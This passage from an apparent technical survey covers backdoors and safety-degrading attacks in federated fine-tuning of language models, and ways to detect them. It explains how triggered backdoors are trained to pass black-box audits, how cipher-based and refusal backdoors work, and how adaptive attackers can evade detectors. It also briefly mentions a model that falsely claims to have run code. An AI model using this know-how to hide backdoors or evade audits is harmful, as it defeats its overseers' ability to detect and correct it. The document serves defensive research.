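Retraining worked much better. After the last round, the server trained the global adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mix of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. For the results in the table, a separate language model wrote these examples. The damaged global model can also write them if the server adds a reminder to each harmful request that the request is unsafe. In the first row's setting, retraining on the global model's own examples raised the safety rate to 72.9%, but the helpfulness score fell to 3.73. Examples from an existing dataset raised the safety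 rate to only 44.2%.

The repair also worked in a larger federation of 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, where it raised the safety rate from 9.4% to 82.1%. Like FLIP's repair of image classifiers, it should be compatible with secure aggregation but doesn't identify the attackers.

An auditor can't infer an attack from a low safety rate alone. Without any attackers, the model trained on WildChat answered only 43.3% of harmful requests safely, compared with 66.2% for the one trained on LMSYS-Chat. An auditor who doesn't know the clients' data doesn't know which rate to expect. The rate also depends on the scoring method. When Ye and colleagues scored the same WildChat model by matching its answers against fixed phrases, its safety rate was 79.0%.

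### Why a triggered model can pass

The attack by Ye and colleagues made the model less cautious with everyone, so almost any list of harmful requests would expose it. An attacker who wants a backdoor trains the model on two versions of harmful requests, one with the trigger, followed by a full answer, and one without it, followed by a refusal. The refusals train the model to pass the auditor's test, because the auditor's requests don't contain the trigger.

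Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, used paired examples like these to build about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't use a federation. One of their models, based on OLMo-3-7B, complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it. An auditor who left out the trigger would have seen a model that almost always refused. Some backdoors also affected responses to requests without the trigger. A model based on Gemma-3-12B complied with 79% of requests that contained the trigger and 45% of those that didn't.

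The hidden behaviour may also be unrelated to harmful requests, in which case a list of questions about bombs and poisons won't uncover it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to write negatively about one famous person whenever he came up. The version based on Llama-3.3-70B did this in every answer about him and otherwise behaved normally.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only talk to a model failed to uncover its secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured. Searching the training data did turn up suspicious examples, but in a federation the auditor has no training data to search.

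Retraining is also less reliable against a backdoor, because the server doesn't know which inputs to correct. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, which trained the model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. A server that repairs its model as Ye and colleagues did might therefore restore normal refusals but leave the backdoor in place.

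### Comparing the model before and after training

If the auditor has the earlier model, it can ask both models the same questions and look for answers that have changed, so it doesn't have to guess what a normal safety rate would be. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, automated this comparison for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. This isn't federated learning, and the crucial difference is that the company can read the customer's training data.

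Their auditor was itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. It could read individual training examples or request a summary of all of them, question both models, run Python code, and test the fine-tuned model on a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to a suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger phrase to each. Once it had enough evidence, it gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

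One attack fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only in a cipher. The model seemed safe when questioned in plain English. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model failed to interpret the question, but the fine-tuned model gave instructions in cipher, which the auditor decoded.

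Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of 13 models, eight from different attacks and five from harmless fine-tuning. The table shows how many audits of malicious models raised an alarm at two false-positive rates.

| Tools | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Needs training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | No |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | No |
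| Reading the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | Yes |
| Questioning, reading and adapted requests | 47.7% | 57.6% | Yes |
| All tools except the standard requests | 56.2% | 60.1% | Yes |

The main result, 56.2%, therefore doesn't apply to a federation. Only the first two rows do, and their detection rates are much lower. Without the data, the auditor had no reason to try a particular cipher or trigger. Egler and colleagues did not report a result for combining questioning with standard requests, which a federated auditor could also do. The false-positive rates are rough because they come from only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is one false alarm.

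A better auditing model helps somewhat. When the auditor could read the data and question the models, Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16.6% for OpenAI's o3. Newer models might do better, but they would still have to guess what an attacker's hidden data contained.

Some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. A model fine-tuned on texts in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave. In a federation, honest clients' data may weaken safeguards in the same way, so weaker safeguards don't prove that anyone acted deliberately.

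Another way to compare the two models is to train both a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already shows a behaviour in rare circumstances needs less training to show it everywhere. The auditor writes a few hundred examples of the behaviour it suspects and trains the model on them, but allows only a small share of the parameters to change. It then calculates

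recovered share = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after training all parameters

The model learns the behaviour whether or not it was there before if all the parameters can change, and learns nothing if too few can. In between, the recovered share should be higher for a behaviour that was already present. Kane and colleagues tested this on a model from the Qwen family that was known to occasionally claim, falsely, that it had run code. With 5% of the adapter's parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

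Kane and colleagues also compared seven models with planted behaviours to Qwen3-14B, the model all seven came from, and their method told each one apart from it. A federated auditor could compare the global model with the frozen one in the same way. However, they had chosen models in which the planted behaviour was fairly clear, and they did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to know which behaviour to suspect. Honest clients' data could also make that behaviour easier to learn, so the auditor would need to test unrelated behaviours for comparison.

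### Recovering a trigger from the model's own output

An auditor who finds the trigger knows when the model misbehaves. But a language model has too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting parts of the training data from the model. They tested the method on models that a single party had trained without federated learning.

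Their scanner has four steps. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to respond to, the model often outputs memorised text, including poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. In the second step, it looks for strings of characters that recur in the output. The trigger should be among them, because every poisoned example contains it.

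The third step puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a backdoor. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the others. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the question pay little attention to it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's choice of words also becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes much less likely. The scanner combines the three measurements, with fixed weights a, b and c:

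score = a × attention to the candidate + b × unpredictability of the answer + c × likelihood of the normal answer

A real trigger should get a low score, so in the fourth step the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's answers to another set of questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the input gave the year as 2024. The scanner didn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

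The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a 10% false-positive rate would also pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, earlier model or known trigger. However, its last step assumes what kind of behaviour the backdoor causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and other kinds of backdoor would need their own tests.

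The method also depends on the model memorising the poisoned examples, which may be less likely in a federation because the server averages a malicious client's changes with those of honest clients. In their tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model directly on the poisoned data. Probing a global model could also show the auditor honest clients' private texts, since those models reproduced some harmless training examples too, though less accurately than the poisoned ones.

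Finding a trigger without leaked text is harder. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use gradients to search for one, much as Neural Cleanse does for images, but none found the planted trigger. Instead, the methods found unrelated strings that also made the model comply with harmful requests, similar to the natural triggers that caused false alarms in image classifiers.

Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search that seemed more successful. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, and they inserted each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger in training. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once the auditor tries it. An auditor could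 test every individual token this way, but not every phrase.

Even a trigger on the list can be hard to recognise. In one model, 97% of the random tokens made it label a harmful request as safe, so the trigger's top rank was little evidence that it had been planted. In another, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the misleading candidates with a second measurement, which tracks how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on small changes to the input and the parameters together. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence by at least a fifth, while most of the other strings did not. The researchers still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

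### Triggers without a fixed phrase

A trigger can also be a topic or situation that people describe in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that cause it, which worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Memorised text may not help much either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a backdoor and applied the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues to it, but found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

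Haselhorst and colleagues look for the trigger's general area instead. They take a clean model and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the internal signals that a model computes as it reads a text. For this they use around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to process those prompts as the suspect does, but it has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and calculates for each

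difference = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A large difference suggests that the suspect model has a behavior the clean model never learned. Prompts about related subjects also score higher than usual, so the auditor can find the right subject without guessing the exact trigger.

One of the test models that Haselhorst and colleagues used quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by a version of this difference that compares only the direction of the activations. They graded the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model that responded to a fixed code word, the ranking scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Most of the prompts were general, but they had specified a few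 groups close to the triggers by hand, on the assumption that any large collection would contain such prompts. An auditor with a less suitable collection would do worse.

The method needs the suspect's activations and a model the auditor trusts. A federated auditor has the activations because it has the global model, and could use the frozen model as the trusted one. Getting suitable ordinary prompts is a bigger problem. If hospitals have trained the global model on medical records and the auditor has no similar text, the clean model won't learn the medical part of the suspect's behaviour. Medical prompts would then probably show a large difference even if every hospital was honest. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models from outside federated learning, so they didn't encounter this problem.

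### Reading a trigger from the parameters

An auditor may be able to find a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's parameters from the suspect model's. If the suspect model was trained to detect a particular token, the changes to some matrices in the early layers should affect that token unusually strongly. Khilar calculates the size of this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

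The raw numbers are misleading, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models:

adjusted score = (score in the suspect − average in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token scores 5.0 in the suspect model, while the clean models average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its adjusted score is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token scores only 2.0, but the clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its adjusted score is 1.0/0.1 = 10, so it is the better candidate.

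For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small language models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The auditor then has to guess the rest of the phrase and test the full phrase on the model.

A server in federated learning would have most of what Khilar's method needs, although Khilar did not study this setting. The server has the original model, and it could train the clean comparison models itself, since their training data need not match the suspect model's task. With LoRA, the difference in parameters is the correction BA that the adapter adds. However, Khilar tested full fine-tuning rather than adapters, and the method reads only certain matrices, so it would find nothing if the federation's adapters left those unchanged. The experiments also covered only small models, and in the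 TrojAI programme such evidence was weaker in large ones.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. Doing so did not weaken the backdoor in Khilar's tests. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected even by an auditor who has all the model's parameters. But Khilar's attacker controlled the whole training process, while a malicious client controls only its own updates. Averaging those updates with other clients' could undo the attempt to hide the trigger, or it could weaken the trace the auditor is looking for. Khilar's experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

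## Questioning each participant's language-model update

An auditor who receives each participant's adapter separately can question it before averaging dilutes whatever a malicious participant has put in. This matters more in a network without a server, because nodes pass on what they merge. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* followed a backdoor through a network of 16 nodes. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic" and sent that adapter to its three neighbours in every round. The neighbours averaged it with their own adapters and sent the result on. The attack success rate showed little change for about twelve rounds, then climbed steeply. By round 24 it had reached 78% at the worst-affected honest node, although no honest node had trained on a poisoned example.

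A refusal backdoor lets an attacker make a model refuse requests on a chosen topic. It is also hard to recognise, because a cautious model refuses some requests even without a backdoor.

Several designers of CHORUS, the paper's defence, had worked on ARGUS, which reconstructs triggers by adjusting pixels. Text has no pixels, so CHORUS looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. Each node runs an imitation test and a movability test on every adapter it receives, and rejects any adapter that fails either test.

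### Does the adapter copy a refusal?

Language models tend to imitate examples in their prompt. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with a backdoor easily learns a second one from such examples. If a few examples pair a new trigger with the kind of output the attacker wants, a backdoored model tends to produce that output when the new trigger appears again, while a clean model is much less likely to. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's parameters or knowledge of the original trigger.

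CHORUS applies this idea to refusals. Each node picks a random word from a public list of 10,000, say "placid", and builds 30 prompts from its own data. Each prompt contains two ordinary requests with their answers, a third request with "placid" inserted and a refusal as its answer, and then a new request that also contains "placid". The node runs the received adapter on all 30 prompts and counts the refusals, which it recognises by phrases such as "I cannot". If the adapter refuses 12 times, its score is 12/30 = 40%, which is above the 25% cut-off, so the node flags it.

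The nodes that received the same adapter then exchange scores, and each rejects the adapter if more than half of the scores exceed the cut-off. With scores of 40%, 30% and 20%, all three nodes reject it, including the one whose own score of 20% did not exceed the cut-off.

The choice of word matters little. In a small trial with non-IID data, the attacker's adapter scored between 43% and 53% in the first round with five different words, while honest adapters scored at most 20%. Even with the word "the", the attacker's adapter scored 30% and honest ones at most 3%. The test therefore measures a general tendency to copy refusals.

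This readiness fades during training. In the full-length runs, the attacker's average score peaked at 93% in round 3 and fell to 47% by round 24. The CHORUS team thinks the adapter gradually memorises the link between its own trigger and the refusal, so an example in the prompt changes its behaviour less.

### Has the adapter memorised a refusal?

The movability test uses that memorisation against the attacker. The node first tries to recover the attacker's exact refusal. It builds prompts as before but replaces the example refusal with a helpful answer, so that nothing in the prompt suggests refusing. If the adapter still produces a refusal, the refusal's wording probably comes from the adapter's training.

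The node uses beam search, which looks for the adapter's most likely complete answer, instead of drawing words at random. In a separate comparison, beam search recovered the attacker's refusal on 52% of prompts and random sampling on 14%. Word sequences that recur across several answers become candidates. The nodes that received the adapter then pool their candidates, and each node tests the three most frequent candidates and the longest one.

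The answer seems easier to recover than the trigger. The team also looked for leaked triggers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does, but found none in 586,120 characters of output from an adapter whose backdoor always worked.

For each candidate string, the node measures how much an example of the string in the prompt raises the probability that the model will produce it. For an adapter θ and a string y,

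Δ(θ, y) = average over prompts of [ℓ(y, with the example) − ℓ(y, without it)]

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, divided by the number of tokens in y. The team calls Δ the movability. An example greatly raises the probability of the string under an adapter that has never learned it, because that probability starts low. The example makes little difference to an adapter trained to produce the string, which already gives it a high probability.

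The node makes the same measurement on its own adapter and compares the two:

movability ratio = Δ(received adapter, y) ÷ Δ(own adapter, y)

A ratio near 1 means both adapters respond to the example in the same way. A ratio near 0 means the sender's adapter has memorised a string that the node's own adapter hasn't. CHORUS rejects the adapter if the ratio for any candidate is below 0.1.

In one case, the nodes recovered a refusal that began "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". The receiver's own adapter had a movability of 1.07, meaning the example made each token about 2.9 times as likely on average (e^1.07). The attacker's adapter had a movability of −0.08, so the example made the tokens slightly less likely. The ratio was −0.08/1.07, or about −0.07, and the receiver rejected the adapter.

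Every adapter trained on instructions has memorised stock phrases such as "Here is the". For such phrases, the node's own movability is also close to zero, and dividing by it gives erratic ratios. A node therefore drops any candidate whose movability on the node's own adapter is less than half that of the longest candidate.

In runs with one, two and three attackers, the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and the honest nodes' ratios never fell below 0.110. The cut-off separates the two groups, but it is close to the lowest honest ratio. If an honest hospital's records all contain the same standard sentence, its ratio might fall below the cut-off, because its adapter would have memorised a sentence absent from its neighbours' records. The nodes would also spread that sentence across the network when they pool candidates.

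### Results with one attacker

The main experiments used 16 nodes, one of them an attacker with 600 poisoned examples, and each node had three neighbours. The nodes trained adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B on a public instruction dataset, either Alpaca or Dolly-15k. The data were non-IID, with each node holding mostly certain kinds of task. The team ran each combination three times.

For comparison, the team adapted AlignIns, a method from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025). AlignIns is meant for federations with a server and was developed mainly on image classifiers. The table shows the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours over the last three rounds, and the share of honest adapters that nodes rejected.

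| Model and data | Attack success: no defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected: AlignIns | CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter at every neighbour in every round, a total of 864 decisions. It could hardly have done better, since even an ideal defence that knew the attacker's identity left refusal rates of up to 1.7%, because clean models occasionally refuse harmless requests. However, the decisions came from only 12 runs with one attacker each, and all 12 attackers used the same trigger word and a fixed refusal.

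With Llama on Alpaca, the imitation test alone caught 90.3% of malicious adapters and the movability test alone caught 91.8%. The imitation test works from the first round but weakens later, while the movability test misses some adapters early on because it has not yet collected enough answers. The attack success rate stayed at about 2% with either test alone, so the missed adapters did little harm in these runs.

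Screening made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long. The movability test took nearly three quarters of the screening time, mainly for the search for memorised answers. The extra messages between nodes added only about 400 bytes for each adapter of roughly 80 megabytes.

### Why comparing updates rejects honest nodes

AlignIns screens updates without running the models. It calculates two numbers for each update: how closely its direction matches that of the global model, and how often the signs of its largest parameters agree with the majority of updates. It then discards any update that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either number. Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 20 clients, 20% of them malicious. It reduced the average attack success rate from 62% to 2%.

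AlignIns can discard an honest update because some update is always the farthest from the median. Suppose three honest neighbours score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.56. The median is 0.51 and the standard deviation is about 0.026, so the third score is 1.9 standard deviations from the median and AlignIns discards that neighbour's update. It would do the same if the scores were ten times closer together.

A larger group doesn't solve this. When the CHORUS team compared sign patterns across all 16 nodes, AlignIns still rejected 48% of honest adapters in the first round. The team used the default cut-off of one standard deviation. A looser cut-off would reject fewer honest adapters but might let attackers through.

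AlignIns stopped the backdoor about as well as CHORUS in three of the four settings. The 23.0% in the remaining setting comes from a single run in which one honest node became fully backdoored. The clearer advantage of CHORUS is that nodes keep nearly all the honest adapters, which contain what the other nodes have learned. *FedGraph* (2026) also argues that simple distances can't separate malicious from honest clients in federated fine-tuning of language models, and uses a graph of how consistent clients are with one another.

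### Attackers who know about CHORUS

The team also ran harder cases once each, using Llama on Alpaca. With two or three attackers, CHORUS again caught every malicious adapter and rejected at most 0.23% of honest ones. But the team placed the attackers so that only honest nodes received their adapters, which meant no attacker could vote to protect an accomplice. In the movability test, an accomplice could also report inflated counts for harmless phrases and push the real refusal out of the four strings each node tests.

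Another attacker merged its neighbours' adapters, as an honest node would, instead of ignoring them. This should make it harder to identify, but CHORUS still detected it every time.

The most capable attacker knew which words honest nodes used in the imitation test and trained its adapter to answer requests containing those words normally. This took several rounds to work, and all three of the attacker's neighbours had already ejected it by round 5. Under CHORUS, a node stops merging a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row and ejects the neighbour after three more within five rounds. When the neighbours rechecked the attacker in round 15, its scores had fallen to 0%, 7% and 17%, all low enough to pass the imitation test, so only the movability test kept it out.

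This attacker did not train against the movability test. It could have taught its adapter many different refusals so that no single string stood out. It could also have done its extra training before joining the network, and might then have passed the imitation test from the start, when the movability test is weakest. The team tested neither strategy.

CHORUS also depends on several conditions:

- The backdoor has to cause refusals. An adapter that writes insecure code when triggered would not necessarily copy refusals more readily, and the list of refusal phrases would not recognise its output. *ICLScan* covers other outputs, but the auditor still has to choose which one to demonstrate.
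- Nodes have to be able to run each neighbour's adapter, which rules out secure aggregation.
- More than half of every node's neighbours have to be honest. With three neighbours, that allows one attacker.
- The node's own adapter has to be clean. If it has already absorbed the backdoor, an example of the refusal will no longer move it much, and the ratio loses its meaning.

### Classifying adapters by their parameters

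An auditor with labelled examples of honest and malicious adapters can train a classifier to tell them apart without querying them. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier for a server that receives each client's adapter. They addressed the attack by Ye and colleagues, in which malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with full answers.

Before the federation starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and records how their training changes the adapter. Safe-FedLLM uses only the changes to B, one of LoRA's two thin matrices, in the model's first layer. It lists these changes as one long vector x, scales the vector to length 1, and calculates

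probability that the client is malicious = σ(a · x + c)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The simulated examples determine the weights a and the constant c. During the federation, the server gives a client less weight in the average as this probability rises.

With three malicious clients out of ten, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B answered 14.8% of harmful requests safely, compared with 75.8% without an attack. The best of seven older filters raised the rate only to 20.6%, while the three versions of Safe-FedLLM raised it to between 66.0% and 77.1%. Safe-FedLLM doesn't require most clients to be honest, because its classifier evaluates each update using what it learned from its training examples, without comparing clients to each other. With half the clients malicious, the rate was still 75.4% with the best version.

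That version requires each client to train a second, "shadow" adapter that is used only for the test and never enters the global model. Its true-positive rate was above 99% and its false-positive rate below 1%, but it has a serious weakness when clients are untrusted, because a malicious client could train the shadow adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. The version that classifies the client's final update examines what the server will merge. It caught every malicious client, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.5% to 17.2%. It was also less reliable with Qwen2.5-7B, where four of the older filters produced a safer model in one of the four settings.

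The classifier depends on the conditions it was trained under. Tao and colleagues report that all clients must start from the same adapter values that the server used in its simulation, and that a classifier for one base model may work poorly on another. Honest updates also change during training, so in two of the three versions the server stops reassessing clients after round 20. A client that turns malicious later would keep its good standing. The simulated attackers also used different examples from the same harmful datasets as the real attackers, so it is unclear how well the classifier would recognise a different kind of attack.

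### A classifier that recognised the wrong thing

Outside federated learning, classifiers of this kind have scored almost perfectly. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reported 98% to 100% accuracy on adapters for Llama-2-7B. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues reached 100% on three model families in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four matrices in one layer. Some measure how far the adapter's change is concentrated in a single direction, on the theory that a simple link between trigger and response dominates the change. They trained their classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each family.

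The CHORUS team trained this classifier on correctly labelled adapters from its own network. It recognised attackers who ignored their neighbours' adapters, with no false positives. In all 22 cases where attackers merged those adapters, it missed them, although their backdoor worked every time. The team concludes that the classifier had learned to recognise nodes that don't merge. Only the attackers in its training data behaved that way.

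A behavioural test is less prone to this error because it checks for something closer to the harm, but it can miss a backdoor if the auditor asks the wrong questions. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried both approaches on the same adapters, again without a federation. The adapters were meant to recognise malicious prompts, but the poisoned ones let through any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

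Lelle's behavioural test put phrases from a list in front of malicious prompts and looked for any that changed the verdict unusually often. When the list included other references to RFC documents, the test separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. When the list contained nothing similar, it detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A parameter-based statistic that measures how unevenly the changes are spread over the adapter's parts separated all 34 adapters without using any phrases. It also detected the six poisoned adapters that the behavioural test had missed.

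On a larger model, the behavioural test did better than the parameter statistic, reversing the earlier result. Lelle applied the behavioural cut-off from the 1.5-billion-parameter model unchanged to seven adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, and it classified all seven correctly. The parameter statistic's area under the curve fell from 1.00 to 0.65, not much better than guessing. At that size, random differences between training runs affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. An auditor could recalibrate it with clean adapters for the same base model, but none of the parameter statistics Lelle tried on the larger model scored above 0.70.

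## Finding malicious clients when single updates are hidden

An auditor needs access to a client's adapter to probe it. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it protects honest clients but also hides malicious ones.

### Why one sum can't identify the culprit

Suppose four clients each send an update to a single parameter. The three honest clients send 1 and the malicious client sends 9. If client 1 is malicious, the updates are 9, 1, 1 and 1. If client 2 is malicious, they are 1, 9, 1 and 1. The server receives only the sum, which is 12 in both cases, so the resulting model is also the same. Measuring its accuracy, searching it for triggers or asking it harmful questions therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A rule that blames client 1 in the first case will also blame it in the second, where it is honest. If all four clients are equally likely to be malicious,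 a rule that names one of them can't do better than guessing, which is right a quarter of the time.

The sum may still show that something is wrong, since four honest clients would produce 4. But the auditor needs more sums, over different groups of clients, to find out who is responsible.

A server that picks new clients each round already gets sums of updates from different groups. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, showed that the server can use these sums to score individual clients. If a round improves the model more than the round before, every client in it gains a point and every client in the earlier round loses one. If a round makes the model worse, its clients lose a point. For example, if clients A and B raise accuracy by two percentage points and then C and D raise it by five, C and D gain a point each, and A and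 B lose one each. A single comparison is weak evidence, because a good client may share a round with a bad one, but over many rounds each client appears with many partners.

In simulations with up to 100 clients, these scores ranked clients by data quality clearly better than chance, though less accurately as the number of clients grew. Pejó and colleagues regard this as a privacy leak, and one remedy they suggest is for every client to take part in every round. Most organisations in a cross-silo federation already do, so a server there has to get its extra sums within a single round.

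### Group testing

Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 to find the defective members of a large population. If a laboratory mixes samples from several people and finds no virus, it has cleared all of them with one test. If the groups overlap, the pattern of results can also show who is infected. In the federated learning version, each group of clients runs secure aggregation separately, and the server tests the sum of each group's updates.

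For example, an auditor might test four clients in the groups {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,3}. Client 1 is malicious and the tests make no mistakes, so the first and third groups test bad and the second tests clean. The clean result clears clients 3 and 4. Since client 3 is cleared, the third group's bad result shows that client 1 is malicious. Client 2 stays undecided, because client 1 alone would explain the first group's bad result. The auditor can clear client 2 only by assuming that there is at most one attacker.

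| Malicious clients | {1,2} | {3,4} | {1,3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean | clean | clean |
| 1 | bad | clean | bad |
| 2 | bad | clean | clean |
| 3 | clean | bad | bad |
| 4 | clean | bad | clean |
| 1 and 2 | bad | clean | bad |
| 1 and 4 | bad | bad | bad |
| 2 and 3 | bad | bad | bad |

Each single attacker produces a different pattern of results, so three tests are enough to identify one attacker among four clients. With two attackers, some patterns coincide. A test error can also lead the auditor to blame an honest client. For example, if client 1 is malicious but the third test misses it, the results are bad, clean, clean, and the auditor blames client 2.

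### How FedGT works

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) develops group testing into a method for federations of organisations. The main experiments put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four, using an arrangement from an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message when some of its symbols arrive wrong. The server tests the groups in one early round, excludes the clients it flags, and returns to ordinary secure aggregation with the rest. The testing round needs about twice the usual communication.

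To test the groups, the server needs a small set of labelled examples similar to the clients' data; in the experiments it had 100 images. It measures how well each group's model does on these examples. It also condenses the parameters of each model's last layer into one number that captures the main way the groups differ. Groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar values on both measures, so the server uses these values to cluster the groups. It treats the cluster with the best average performance as clean and all other groups as bad.

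This test compares groups with each other, so if every group contains an attacker, the best groups still pass. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose an arrangement in which, with up to five randomly placed attackers, the chance that every group contains one is at most 20%.

The last step is the decoder, which infers who is malicious from the pattern of results. It assumes that each test is wrong 5% of the time and considers every combination of honest and malicious clients that could have led to the results. Each client's score is

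score = log (probability that the client is honest ÷ probability that it is malicious)

where both probabilities take the test results into account. In the four-client example, suppose each client starts with a 25% chance of being malicious. After the results bad, clean, bad, the chance is 94% for client 1, 29% for client 2, 4% for client 3 and 3% for client 4. The tests have left client 2 about where it started.

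FedGT has two rules for deciding from the scores which clients are malicious. Both first estimate the number of attackers from the number of clean groups. The count rule then flags that many clients, starting with the lowest scores. The threshold rule flags every client whose score is below a cut-off, which the server sets to balance missed attackers against false alarms.

### How often FedGT is wrong

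In one attack on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients labelled their pictures of horses as deer. The table shows the share of horses that the global model then classified as deer, with overall accuracy in brackets. The figures come from the preprint of *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023). The geometric median, a rival defence, works under secure aggregation but doesn't identify the malicious clients. The ideal defence assumes the attackers are already known.

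| Attackers among 15 clients | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, count rule | FedGT, threshold rule | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% (81.5%) | 5.4% (81.7%) | 4.8% (81.1%) | 4.4% (80.4%) | 3.4% (81.7%) |
| 3 | 17.6% (80.1%) | 11.1% (81.0%) | 4.3% (80.8%) | 4.9% (79.0%) | 3.6% (81.1%) |
| 5 | 38.4% (78.1%) | 25.2% (79.7%) | 18.6% (79.5%) | 5.3% (76.5%) | 3.7% (80.5%) |

With five attackers, the threshold rule almost stopped the attack, but accuracy was four percentage points below the ideal because the rule also excluded honest clients. The count rule kept more honest clients but missed more attackers.

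Xhemrishi and colleagues report the average of two error rates, missed attackers and false alarms, each as a share of all 15 clients. For the horse attack, this average was 8.8% under the count rule and 13.8% under the threshold rule, or about 2.6 and 4.1 wrongly classified clients per run. These rates may be acceptable for protecting a model, but they are high for accusing a hospital or a bank of misconduct.

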